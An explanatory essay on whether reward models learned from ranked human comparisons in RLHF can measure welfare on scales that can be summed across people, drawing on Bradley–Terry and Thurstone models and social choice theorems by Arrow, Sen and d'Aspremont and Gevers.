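# Can reward learning from ranked comparisons recover welfare magnitudes that can be summed across people?

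## Reward learning from comparisons and the kinds of welfare scale

Reward learning methods turn human judgements about an AI system's behaviour into a numerical score, then train the system to score highly. The judgements are usually comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became famous with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) says that RLHF is now one of several stages in training a language model, and that it shapes style and subtle preferences that people find hard to quantify.

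Comparisons record an order, but the training that follows uses the scores learned from them as amounts. Some researchers want those amounts to measure how well people fare. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi to motivate a reward that adds up the utilities of all users. Adding up gains and losses requires knowing how large each one is.

Suppose a health assistant needs one standard reply to people who mention a headache. Reply x is short and reassuring. Reply y is longer and lists warning signs. Ana and Ben slightly prefer x, because it saves them a minute. Carla has one of the symptoms on the list and would overlook it if she got x. Assume for now that welfare comes in units, and that a unit is the same size for everyone.

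| What Carla would overlook | Ana's gain from x | Ben's gain from x | Carla's gain from x | People who favour x | Sum of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious illness | +1 | +1 | −10 | 2 of 3 | −8 |
| A trivial ailment | +1 | +1 | −1 | 2 of 3 | +1 |

Counting how many people prefer each reply favours x in both rows. Summing their gains favours y in the first row and x in the second. If the three people are fully informed and each compares the two replies once, they give the same answers in both rows, so those answers cannot show which row is true. It is less obvious whether a much larger set of comparisons could.

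### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard method goes back to InstructGPT, the OpenAI model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022). The researchers started with a language model already trained on written demonstrations and hired about 40 contractors as annotators to provide comparisons as training data. For each prompt, an annotator ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. The researchers dropped ties and, to save money, had only one annotator label most comparisons.

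The next step fits a reward model, a function that gives every response a number. The standard assumption about how the numbers relate to the choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(x chosen over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[r(x) − r(y)]))

Here r(x) and r(y) are the scores of the two responses, and β is choice sharpness, which is how reliably people's choices reflect a given score difference. The log-odds of choosing x equal β times the score difference. Reward modelling normally sets β to 1. Equal scores then mean an even chance, and annotators choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time when the gap is 1, 88% when it is 2, and 95% when it is 3. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which brought the method to modern neural networks, compares it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players'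 ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

Fitting means searching for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which the training procedure does by minimising the average of −log P(chosen response over rejected response) across all the pairs. A neural network does the scoring, so it can also score responses that no annotator saw. Dai and Fleisig (2024) note in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that this differs from voting, because an election has to produce a winner, while RLHF has to produce a number for any prompt and response.

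If a large pool of annotators splits as Ana, Ben and Carla do, two thirds of the labels favour x, and the best-fitting gap is ln 2, or about 0.69, in favour of x in both rows of the table. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the usual procedure treats annotators as interchangeable. It models their disagreements as noise around a shared truth, so Carla's label counts as an error that the other two outvote. Such disagreement is common. The InstructGPT annotators agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

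The formula uses only score differences, so the data do not fix the zero point. Adding 5 to every score leaves the predicted choices unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the same is true of adding a different constant for each prompt. A score of 3 on one question and a score of 1 on another therefore do not show which answer is better. Developers fix the zero by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged 0, and Christiano and colleagues rescaled theirs to a mean of 0 and a constant spread.

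In the last step the developers train the policy, meaning the language model considered as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The aim is to maximise

average of r(x) − (1/λ) × KL(policy, reference model)

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, usually the model as it stood before this step. The penalty keeps the policy from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. A larger λ means a weaker penalty. The ideal solution multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(λr(x)) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

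The sizes of the scores start to matter here. If the reference model gives x and y equal probability, the gap of 0.69 makes x twice as likely as y when λ = 1. When λ = 5, it makes x 32 times as likely, so users see x 97% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.02, which corresponds to λ = 50, although real training only approximates the ideal solution. The averaging also depends on the sizes of the scores. Ignoring the penalty, a policy that scores 10 half the time and 0 the other half does as well as one that always scores 5, but we couldn't conclude that from the order of the three scores alone.

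### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

Measurement theory sorts scales by how much of their numbering is arbitrary.

| Scale | Everyday example | What one may change freely | What stays true after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Finishing order in a race | Any numbers, so long as the order stays the same | Who beat whom |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | The zero and the size of a degree | How one difference compares in size with another |
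| Ratio | Length | The size of the unit | How many times as long one thing is as another |

The finishing order of a race doesn't show whether the runner in second place was a hundredth of a second or ten minutes behind the winner. Temperatures also let us compare the sizes of differences. The rise from 10°C to 30°C is twice the rise from 10°C to 20°C, and this is also true in Fahrenheit (36 degrees against 18). But 20°C is not twice as warm as 10°C, since these temperatures are 68 and 50 in Fahrenheit. Length has a natural zero, so a two-metre plank is twice as long as a one-metre plank whether we measure in metres or feet.

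Economists' utility functions fall on different rows of this table, depending on what information goes into them. If a utility function only has to match one person's ranking of outcomes, any strictly increasing transformation of it works equally well, as *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) notes. Utilities of 1, 2 and 3 could be replaced with 1, 2 and 300, so the information is ordinal. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility also has to match the person's choices between gambles, which allows far fewer transformations. The textbook *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) shows that a valid utility U stays valid when replaced with aU + b, for any positive a and any b, just as temperatures can be converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit. This information is cardinal, because it lets us say that one gain is twice as large as another.

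Applied to welfare, a level is how well off someone is, a unit is the measure of gains and losses, and the zero is the point at which things are neither good nor bad for that person. Across people, one of these may be comparable when another is not. Suppose three rooms have thermometers with different markings. Finding the warmest room requires matching readings across the thermometers, but finding whether the rooms have warmed on balance since morning requires only that a degree be the same size on each, even if the zeros differ. Similarly, level comparability lets us say whether Carla is better or worse off than Ana, while unit comparability lets us say whether Carla's loss is larger than Ana's gain. Summing gains and losses over a fixed group of people requires unit comparability. The zero matters mainly when the options differ in how many people exist.

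Unit comparability is a strong claim. According to *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), if moving from one response to another raises a cardinal score by 5, that move is worth exactly five moves that raise it by 1. In the headache example, the −10 means that ten people would each have to save a minute to make up for Carla's loss.

### What an annotator's label expresses

An annotator who marks x as better than y may be expressing a preference (they want x), a judgement (x is the better answer of its kind, such as the better summary or the more accurate explanation), or a view about their welfare (their life would go better with x). These often coincide, but a smoker can want a cigarette that is bad for them, and a teacher can judge one essay better than another without gaining anything from either.

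Most labels in RLHF are what Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements, and the InstructGPT instructions support this description. For the final evaluations, annotators had to check that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, and for most tasks they had to put truth and harmlessness above helpfulness. When they labelled the training data, they had to put helpfulness first. One annotator could therefore rank the same two answers in opposite orders in the two phases, although nothing about anyone's welfare had changed. Although the evaluation guidelines otherwise called for judgements, they included a question about preference for borderline cases: which output would the annotator rather receive from an assistant trying to help with the task?

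*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' own views to new cases, provide evidence about some fact or about what a community thinks, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. InstructGPT mostly fits the first role, since the researchers screened applicants partly by how often they agreed with the researchers' own labels. Coyne argues that when instructions leave the role unclear, different annotators will answer different questions, and the reward model will be trained on a mixture of their answers. None of the three roles involves reporting how a response affects the annotator's own life.

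Other projects do ask for preferences. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected 233,319 comparisons from people in five countries and told them to go by personal opinion instead of an external rubric. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had participants pick the answer they would prefer to receive. Such labels better reflect the annotator's own preferences, but they can be unsteady. When ten participants in the latter study repeated their comparisons three days later, they chose the same side 73.9% of the time if they had first called one answer much better, but only 58.6% of the time, not far above chance, if they had called it slightly better. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many labels express no settled preference because people make up an answer on the spot. When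 they removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

Even a steady preference is not a measure of welfare, because people also care about strangers, fairness and the law. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the term "welfare preferences" only for the self-regarding part of what people prefer. In their hypothetical example, most users say they would enjoy a model that writes out copyrighted short stories. That answer is a fine guide to immediate enjoyment, but it doesn't settle what the model should do all things considered, because it leaves out the copyright holders.

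A more basic obstacle in ordinary annotation work is that the annotator has almost nothing at stake. The InstructGPT contractors had to infer what the person who wrote a prompt wanted, and they could not see where the response would end up, so a contractor comparing the two headache replies would be guessing about Carla.

Such guesses can still be evidence about welfare, since an annotator with medical training may know better than Carla what is good for her. But the size of the resulting score can be misleading. Suppose 95% of annotators prefer a reply without a spelling mistake to the same reply with one, and 60% prefer a reply with the correct dose of a drug to one with a dangerous dose, because most of them do not know the correct dose and guess. The Bradley–Terry gaps are then 2.94 for the spelling and 0.41 for the dose. The reward model ranks both pairs correctly, but the gap it assigns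 to the spelling is about seven times as large. The gaps depend on how easily annotators notice a difference and how far they agree about it, and neither has a fixed relation to how much good the better answer does.

### Three questions about a sum of welfare

Getting from labels to a sum of welfare takes three things, and each can be missing while the others are in place.

The first is a scale for each person taken alone. Carla's choices would have to show that overlooking a serious illness is ten times as bad for her as overlooking a trivial ailment, which is more information than a ranking gives. Bradley–Terry scores do have the form of an interval scale, with an arbitrary zero and differences that the data can fix. Whether enough comparisons would solve the problem depends on why people's choices vary, and on whether that variation is related to how much they gain.

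Ana, Ben and Carla could each have a perfect scale without sharing a common unit, so one of Ana's units might not be as large as one of Carla's. Training on their pooled comparisons still weights Ana against Carla in some way, whether or not anyone chose that weighting. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that when contractors who do not represent the public supply the labels, the resulting policy follows "an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences".

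A single reward number has to combine a saved minute, a missed diagnosis, a friendly tone and a true sentence, which requires exchange rates between them. Dai and Fleisig explicitly assume in their model that all alternatives are commensurable, meaning that there is a well-defined comparison between any two. Annotators do not always find one. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, people comparing two video clips could prefer either clip, call them equally good, or say they were unable to compare them. The researchers excluded that last group of answers from the data.

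## What information about welfare a sum needs

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen published a test of whether a given kind of welfare information can support a given way of ranking options. Ordinal, interval and ratio scales all involve some arbitrary choice of numbers, and the test applies this idea to many people's welfare at once.

Let uᵢ(x) be the welfare of person i if option x comes about. A profile gives this number for every person and every option, and a rule turns each profile into a ranking of the options for the group. Sen's test first specifies which changes to the numbers preserve the information in them. If a permitted change turns one profile into another, the two carry the same information, and the rule must rank the options identically in both. For example, if welfare has no natural unit, multiplying everyone's numbers by ten only changes an arbitrary unit, so the rule's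 ranking must stay the same.

The more changes we permit, the less information the numbers contain. These are the main versions of the condition, following the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* entry. Here a and aᵢ are positive, φ is any strictly increasing function, and a subscript i marks anything that may differ from person to person.

| Assumption | Permitted change | What one can still compare |
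|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, no comparability | uᵢ → φᵢ(uᵢ) | Two options for the same person |
| Cardinal, no comparability | uᵢ → aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ | Also the sizes of one person's gains |
| Level comparability | uᵢ → φ(uᵢ) | How well off different people are |
| Unit comparability | uᵢ → auᵢ + bᵢ | The sizes of different people's gains |
| Full comparability | uᵢ → auᵢ + b | Both levels and gains across people |

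### Why separate scales are not enough

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 concerns the first row. Suppose there are at least two people and three options. Arrow asked for a rule that meets five conditions:

- It works for every possible profile.
- It produces a complete ranking without cycles.
- If everyone is better off with x than with y, it ranks x above y.
- Its ranking of x against y depends only on people's welfare under x and y (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
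- No single person's preferences always decide the ranking.

With ordinal information and no comparability, no rule meets all five. Majority voting, for instance, can produce a cycle. If one person ranks the options x, y, z, another y, z, x, and a third z, x, y, majorities prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x.

Sen proved that the impossibility also holds for the second row, so giving each person a cardinal welfare scale does not avoid it. He concluded that "cardinality alone seems to kill no dragons" (quoted in Baccelli 2022, *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*).

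The reason is the independence condition, under which a rule comparing x with y may use only two numbers per person, their welfare with x and their welfare with y. As d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) point out in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, comparing one gain with another takes at least three measurements. In the headache example, let Carla's welfare with the short reply x be 0. Her welfare with the longer reply y is 10 if x would make her overlook a serious illness, and 1 if it would make her overlook a trivial ailment. If Carla's unit of welfare can't be compared with other people's, we may divide her numbers by ten, which turns the serious case into the trivial one, so the rule must give the same ranking in both.

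With a suitable aᵢ and bᵢ, the same rescaling turns any two numbers into any other two in the same order. For a single pair of options, this leaves only who prefers which, the information Arrow started with. A third reply z, worth 5 to Carla in the serious case, would show that the step from x to y is twice the step from x to z, but under independence the rule cannot use z when it ranks x against y. So even perfect reward functions for Ana, Ben and Carla, each on its own scale, would not show whether Carla's loss outweighs the other two people's gains.

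### What a common unit adds

Unit comparability removes the subscript from a, and that is enough for a sum. If we change every person's numbers from uᵢ to auᵢ + bᵢ, the difference between the two totals becomes

Σ[auᵢ(x) + bᵢ] − Σ[auᵢ(y) + bᵢ] = a × Σ[uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)]

The person-specific shifts bᵢ cancel when the totals of two options are compared, and since a is positive, the same option still has the larger total. Person-specific multipliers do not cancel, so they can change which option has the larger total. The example below applies three changes to the same starting numbers for two people. It also shows the result under maximin, which ranks options by the welfare of the worst-off person in each.

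| Change | Ana's welfare (x, y) | Carla's welfare (x, y) | Totals (x, y) | Sum favours | Maximin favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 1 | 2, 5 | 5, 6 | y | x |
| Add 100 to Ana's numbers | 103, 101 | 2, 5 | 105, 106 | y | y |
| Triple Ana's numbers | 9, 3 | 2, 5 | 11, 8 | x | y |
| Take the logarithm of every number | 1.10, 0 | 0.69, 1.61 | 1.79, 1.61 | x | x |

Adding 100 to Ana's numbers doesn't change the ranking by sum, but it reverses the maximin ranking. Taking the logarithm of everyone's numbers reverses only the ranking by sum, because it keeps everyone's levels in the same order. Tripling Ana's numbers reverses both rankings.

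d'Aspremont and Gevers proved that unit comparability does more than permit a sum. Suppose the rule must work for every profile, produce a ranking, satisfy independence, and treat people anonymously, so that swapping their positions makes no difference. Suppose also that it ranks x above y whenever x is better for someone and worse for nobody. If only units are comparable, the one rule that meets these conditions is to rank options by total welfare.

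Independence and the condition about helping someone without hurting anyone together imply that only the welfare numbers matter, whatever the options are. The rule therefore ranks lists of numbers, with one position for each person. Take (2, 9) and (5, 6), which both add up to 11. Because each person's zero is arbitrary, we may subtract 2 from the first person's entry in both lists and 6 from the second person's, which leaves (0, 3) and (3, 0). These differ only in who gets what, so by anonymity they are equally good, and so were the original lists. Longer lists may take several rounds of sorting and subtracting before both contain only zeros, but the same argument shows that lists with equal totals are equally good. If the totals differ, the list with the larger total is better. For example, (5, 6) is better than (2, 8) because it is as good as (2, 9), which is better than (2, 8) for one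 person and worse for nobody.

According to *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts 2006), if we drop anonymity and exclude only dictators, the rule must rank options by a weighted sum. No weight may be negative and at least two must be positive, but the weights are otherwise unrestricted. Tripling one person's weight has the same effect as tripling that person's welfare numbers, so choosing weights and choosing a common unit are the same problem, which the theorem does not solve.

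The theorem is also a weaker argument for utilitarianism than it may seem. Critics object that a sum ignores how welfare is distributed, and d'Aspremont and Gevers say that their assumption about information already rules out attention to distribution. If we can add a different constant to each person's numbers without changing what they mean, the profile doesn't show who is worse off, so no rule could favour that person.

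### Rules that need levels or a zero

A sum over a fixed group of people needs no information about levels, but many other principles do.

Maximin requires level comparability but not a common unit of welfare. d'Aspremont and Gevers also studied leximin, a refinement of maximin that breaks ties by comparing the next-worst-off people, and so on. They derived it by replacing unit comparability with level comparability and adding two mild conditions that the sum also satisfies. The choice between the sum and leximin therefore depends on which comparisons between people one allows.

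A rule that counts how many people fall below a poverty line needs a zero on each person's welfare scale to mark the line. We can stretch each person's scale however we like without changing the count, provided that the line stays at the same place on it.

A rule that gives priority to the worse off without ignoring everyone else needs more information. One common version adds up the square roots of people's welfare, so that a gain counts for more at a low level. For example, if x gives two people welfare levels of 0 and 9, and y gives them 4 each, the square roots add up to 3 for x and 4 for y, so y ranks higher. If we add 100 to all four levels, the totals are 20.44 and 20.40, and x ranks higher. This rule therefore needs a meaningful zero as well as comparable levels and units. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) describes another family of rules, which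 add up −e^(−γu) over everyone, where u is a person's welfare. Adding the same amount to everyone's welfare does not affect their rankings, but changing the unit does, because it acts like a change in γ. Values of γ near zero give almost the same ranking as a plain sum, and very large values approach maximin.

Even with full comparability, our aversion to inequality cannot grow as the inequality does. Suppose we judge welfare levels of 10 and 10 to be as good as 8 and 14. Roberts shows that 10 and 10 must then also be as good as 9 and 12, and as good as 6 and 18, because we may rescale welfare around the point of equality.

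When population size changes, the comparison of totals also depends on where zero is set. Ten people at level 5 have a total of 50, and twenty people at level 3 have 60. If we move the zero up by 2, the totals become 30 and 20, so the smaller population now has the higher total. Comparing averages avoids this problem, but it still requires welfare levels that are comparable between people, since the two populations contain different people. Some philosophers would count an extra life as an improvement only if its welfare exceeds a critical level c. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this requires more than a ratio scale, because a change of unit would change the numerical value of any c other than zero.

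### Rewards with arbitrary zeros

Sen's test applies directly to rewards learned from choices. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) consider a population with several types of user, each with its own reward function. Since choices depend only on differences in reward, we could add a different constant to each type's rewards and still match the data.

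They ask which ways of combining the types' rewards would rank responses in the same order whatever these constants are. Their answer is that the combination must be affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. In the proof, the change in the combined score from one response to another may depend only on the changes in each type's reward. Call it ψ(s), where s lists those changes. Making two changes in succession must have the same effect as making them at once, so

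ψ(s + t) = ψ(s) + ψ(t)

and, if the combination is continuous or monotonic, ψ has to be a weighted sum. (Strictly, the exponential of a weighted sum would also give a stable order, but it is the same order that the weighted sum gives.) Shirali and colleagues choose equal weights for all users, because any other choice would need a strong justification.

The result excludes maximin, which some researchers have proposed for training language models, and Nash welfare, which multiplies people's rewards together. In the example with Ana and Carla, the products are 6 for x and 5 for y, but adding 100 to Ana's numbers changes them to 206 and 505, which reverses the ranking. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off users therefore needs information about welfare levels from a source other than choices between responses.

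This is close to the 1977 theorem, except that the zeros are now arbitrary because of how the data arise. Shirali and colleagues get the common unit, however, by assuming that the same formula holds for every type, so that a given difference in reward produces the same choice probability whoever is choosing. If Ana chooses more consistently than Carla when the same amount is at stake, Ana's learned rewards will be too large relative to Carla's by some unknown factor. Their rewards would then be in private units again, and no weighted sum that includes both of them would be reliable.

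### When we know only whose gain is larger

Unit comparability requires knowing how much more one person gains than another, not just who gains more. Suppose again that Ana and Ben each gain 1 from the short reply, and that Carla loses either 10 or 1.5. An observer who can only rank the three effects by size will report in both cases that Carla's loss is the largest, but the sum is −8 in the first case and +0.5 in the second.

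Roberts proves this as a theorem. If a rule may use only the order of people's gains and losses between x and y, and must meet Arrow's other conditions, it must add up the welfare of two people with equal weights and ignore everyone else. The order is enough for two people because, if they disagree, the sum favors the one with more at stake. With three people, the sum can depend on whether two smaller effects together exceed a larger one, which the order doesn't show.

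Other options can supply the missing information. Suppose there is a third reply z such that moving from x to z would benefit Ana exactly as much as moving from y to x benefits Ben. Ana's gain from moving from y to z then equals the combined gains of Ana and Ben from moving from y to x. We can determine whether moving from y to x increases the sum by comparing that one gain with Carla's loss. With enough options of this kind, an ordering of welfare differences fixes numerical scales with a common unit.

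Roberts says few people realise that the standard theory relies on this. The independence condition in the 1977 theorem stops a rule from using people's welfare under z when it ranks x against y, but we can still use z beforehand to work out how large the numbers for x and y should be. In preference data, a judgement such as "Carla loses more than Ana gains" is therefore useful mainly as part of a much larger set of such judgements.

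### Meaningless or merely missing

When we know only how each person ranks the options, Roberts suggests that a utilitarian could estimate the sum of welfare with the Borda rule. This voting method gives each person's worst option 0 points, the next one 1 point, and so on, then adds up each option's points across people. Rankings alone give us no reason to expect the welfare gap between one pair of neighbouring options to be larger than the gap between another pair, whether for the same person or for different people. The expected gaps are then equal, so the option with the most points has the highest expected total welfare.

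The Borda rule violates independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives an example with fifteen people and four options, where z beats x by 52 points to 51. One person then changes their ranking from y, x, z, w to x, y, w, z. Nobody has changed their mind about whether x is better than z, but x now wins by 52 to 51. This looks like a defect in a voting method, but it makes some sense for estimating how much better x is than z. The person used to place x just above z and now places two other options between them, which is some evidence of a larger gap. The strength of that evidence depends on which other options are listed, and it would be weak if y and w were near-copies of z.

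Borda scores also fall outside the theorem of Shirali and colleagues, because the score of one response depends on the rewards of the others. In practice, reward models fitted to pooled comparisons rank responses by a score of this kind. Baccelli argues that such rules still involve comparisons between people, because dropping independence lets other options into the calculation. People can then be compared by, for example, how many of those options each person places between x and z.

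Whether it makes sense to estimate the missing information depends on why it is missing. Arrow thought that interpersonal comparison of utilities "has no meaning", as quoted in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. If he was right, more data could not help, because there is nothing to estimate. *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) argues that the economist Paul Samuelson's test for meaningful concepts, which drew on positivism, left economists without an accepted language for utility information beyond what choices reveal.

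Roberts separates this view from the view that the comparisons are meaningful but we lack the data. Someone who takes the second view can be cautious and rank two options only when the available information makes it certain which has the larger sum. With nothing but individual rankings, that means staying silent whenever people disagree. The alternative is to estimate, as the Borda rule does, and accept that the result partly reflects guesswork. (Intermediate positions are possible if we know roughly how people's units compare.)

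The second view fits preference data better. Labels don't record how large a difference is, but this doesn't show that the difference has no size. The theorems still apply to the data the developer collected. Any ranking that goes beyond what those data support rests on an added assumption, such as the Borda rule's assumption of equal expected gaps.

Morreau and Weymark (2016) also object, in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, that the standard framework cannot distinguish a real change in people's welfare from a change in the scale. Suppose x gives two people welfare of 40 and 70, and y gives them 50 each. Our rule is to maximise the sum unless someone would fall below a minimum acceptable level of 25, in which case we use maximin. Nobody is below 25, so the rule picks x. Now suppose everyone's welfare really falls by half, to 20 and 35 with x and 25 each with y. One person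 would be below the minimum with x, so the rule picks y. Finally, suppose we start measuring in units half as large, which returns the numbers to 40 and 70 for x and 50 each for y. Nobody's welfare has changed since the previous step, so the rule should still pick y, but independence requires x because the numbers are the same as at the start.

Their remedy is to attach a scale to every set of numbers, including an interpretation of the numbers. The invariance condition then specifies only how to translate a ranking from one scale to another. On any single scale we may use any rule that satisfies the other conditions, so unit comparability no longer forces us to use a sum, and even Arrow's impossibility result no longer follows.

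It disappears because the interpretation adds information that the numbers alone lack. In the example, someone has to know that 25 marks a minimally acceptable life. A reward score comes with no such interpretation, so a developer who wanted to use such a rule would first have to find out what a score of 25 means for the person who has it.

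## Getting a scale from one person's comparisons

Suppose Carla ranks three replies, A above B above C, and gives the same answers every time she is asked. Any utilities in that order fit her ranking, so B could be almost as good as A or almost as bad as C, and asking her again cannot show which.

The ranking does determine the relative size of some steps. The step from C up to A includes the step from C up to B, so it must be larger. Baccelli (2023), in *Ordinal utility differences*, uses this to argue that economists go too far when they call utility differences meaningless under ordinal information. But a ranking orders two upward steps by size only when one includes the other, so it doesn't show whether the step from C to B is larger than the step from B to A.

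Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to Carla's answers does not help. In the training loss that Halpern and colleagues describe, a pair that A always wins contributes log(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is A's score minus B's. This is 0.31 for a gap of 1, 0.0067 for a gap of 5 and 0.000045 for a gap of 10. A larger gap always fits better, so no finite gap fits best. Developers get finite scores because they stop training or penalise large scores. The gaps therefore reflect those decisions, not how strongly Carla prefers A.

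*Algorithmic Decision Processes* (2023) proves that, for a broad class of choosers, the options fall into ordered tiers with no distances between them. An option in a higher tier is always chosen over one in a lower tier. Utility ratios exist only between options in the same tier, where the choice is uncertain.

### Measuring with inconsistency

If Carla sometimes changes her mind, we can count how often. People tend to change their minds often when two options are close and rarely when they are far apart, so the frequency of changes could measure the distance between the options. The psychologist Louis Thurstone turned this idea into a formula in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927).

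Thurstone described an observer who compares samples of handwriting. Each look at a sample produces an impression of its quality, and the impression varies from one look to the next. The observer picks whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment. If sample 1 wins a share p of the comparisons, then

S₁ − S₂ = z(p) × √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the typical impressions that the samples make, measured on a scale with an arbitrary zero. σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much the impressions vary, and r is the correlation between the two impressions. z(p) is the win rate converted to standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% gives 0 and 84% gives 1. In the simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, all impressions vary equally and independently, and the distance between S₁ and S₂ is 1.41 × z(p) in units of their common σ.

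Thurstone defined the scale as the spacing of the samples that makes impressions follow a normal curve. He called the scale an artificial construct and did not claim to have discovered that impressions follow that curve. But he thought the definition was testable, because a spacing that makes the impressions of one sample normal should also make the impressions of the others normal.

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce reached almost the same predictions without any theory of impressions. Luce's Choice Axiom implies that the odds of picking A over B stay the same whatever else is on offer. Each option then has a positive weight, and the chance of picking it equals its share of the total weight. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, note that this is the same as the multinomial logit model, which economists use widely.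 For pairs it is the Bradley–Terry model, in which odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, A must beat C at 6 to 1. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so log-odds can serve as distances.

The comparisons determine only the product of choice sharpness, β, and the score gap. A win rate of 73.1% means log-odds of 1, which fits a gap of 1 with β = 1, a gap of 2 with β = 0.5, or a gap of 0.1 with β = 10. Once we set β, enough comparisons identify the gap between any two options linked by a chain of uncertain choices, and only the zero remains arbitrary. For Carla alone, setting β only chooses a unit, but it matters much more when we want to add her scores to Ana's.

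Both models assume a particular curve linking gaps to win rates. It is possible to do without one. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, call a set of numbers a utility function if a beats b at least as often as c beats d exactly when the gap from a to b is at least as large as the gap from c to d. They report three conditions under which, as the economist Gerard Debreu had shown, such a function exists:

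- If b beats a at one rate and c beats a at a lower rate, then for every rate in between, some option beats a at exactly that rate.
- If a beats b at least as often as c beats d, then a beats c at least as often as b beats d.
- The rate at which x beats z depends continuously on the rates at which x beats y and y beats z.

The numbers are then unique apart from their zero and unit, so they form an interval scale. If each option in a chain beats the next 60% of the time, the steps between them are equal by definition, so we can measure a larger gap by counting how many steps fit into it.

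This requires many options. Suppose Carla has only three, and A beats C 85% of the time, A beats B 80% of the time, and B beats C 60% of the time. If we set A at 1 and C at 0, the definition implies only that B is closer to C than to A, so B could be anywhere between 0 and a half. We can place B more precisely only by assuming a curve.

### How much depends on the curve

Case V uses the normal curve (the probit model), and Bradley–Terry uses the logistic curve. Suppose A beats B 73.1% of the time and B beats C at the same rate. On the logistic curve, each gap is 1, so the gap from A to C is 2 and A should beat C 88.1% of the time. On the normal curve, each gap is 0.616 standard deviations, so the gap from A to C is 1.232 and A should beat C 89.1% of the time.

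Even if we knew the 73.1% rates exactly, Carla would have to compare A with C about 4,000 times before we could tell these predictions apart with reasonable confidence. In *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, Yellott (1977) recalls that Luce published a table showing that the two models make nearly identical predictions for pairs.

The magnitudes are less alike. The next table takes the gap behind a 73.1% win rate as the unit for each curve.

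| Win rate | Gap on the logistic curve | Gap on the normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 73.1% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 6.0 |

Suppose a change to an assistant would improve one kind of reply, and Carla would prefer the new version 99.9% of the time. It would also make six other kinds worse, and for each of these she would prefer the old version 73.1% of the time. If the seven kinds come up equally often, the gain outweighs the total loss by 6.9 to 6 on the logistic scores, but the loss outweighs the gain by 6 to 5.0 on the normal scores. Whether the change counts as an improvement therefore depends on the assumed curve, although the two curves are hard to distinguish over the range where people's choices are noticeably uncertain.

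More data could show which curve is right. In a chain where each option beats the next 60% of the time, the first option should beat the one about 17 steps away 99.9% of the time if the logistic curve is correct, or the one about 12 steps away if the normal curve is. But someone would have to find those options and have Carla judge neighbouring pairs many times.

Yellott also argues from principle that someone choosing between a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk should be just as likely to choose coffee if there are ten identical servings of each. Among models of Thurstone's type, in which each option makes an independent impression with the same kind of variation, only the one that leads to Luce's rule guarantees this. But the argument assumes that Carla forms an independent impression of each of ten identical cups. If identical cups all make the same impression, the normal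 curve also keeps her chance of choosing coffee the same, so the argument gives little reason to trust the logistic curve's magnitudes.

### Whether frequency tracks importance

Even with the right curve, we would be assuming that equally frequent choices correspond to equally large gaps. Thurstone argued in another 1927 paper, *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, that this holds only if all the options are equally easy to judge.

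Thurstone's example has three handwriting samples, A, B and C. Judges' impressions of B vary 1.5 times as much as their impressions of A, and their impressions of C vary 1.5 times as much again. Suppose B is better than A by 1 unit and C is better than B by 1.5 units. The formula then gives a 71% win rate in both comparisons, because the larger gap comes with more variation. It also predicts that C beats A 84.5% of the time, whereas with equal variation the two 71% win rates would imply 86.6%. A researcher who assumed equal variation would probably not notice this small difference, and would place B halfway between A and C instead of 40% of the way from A to C.

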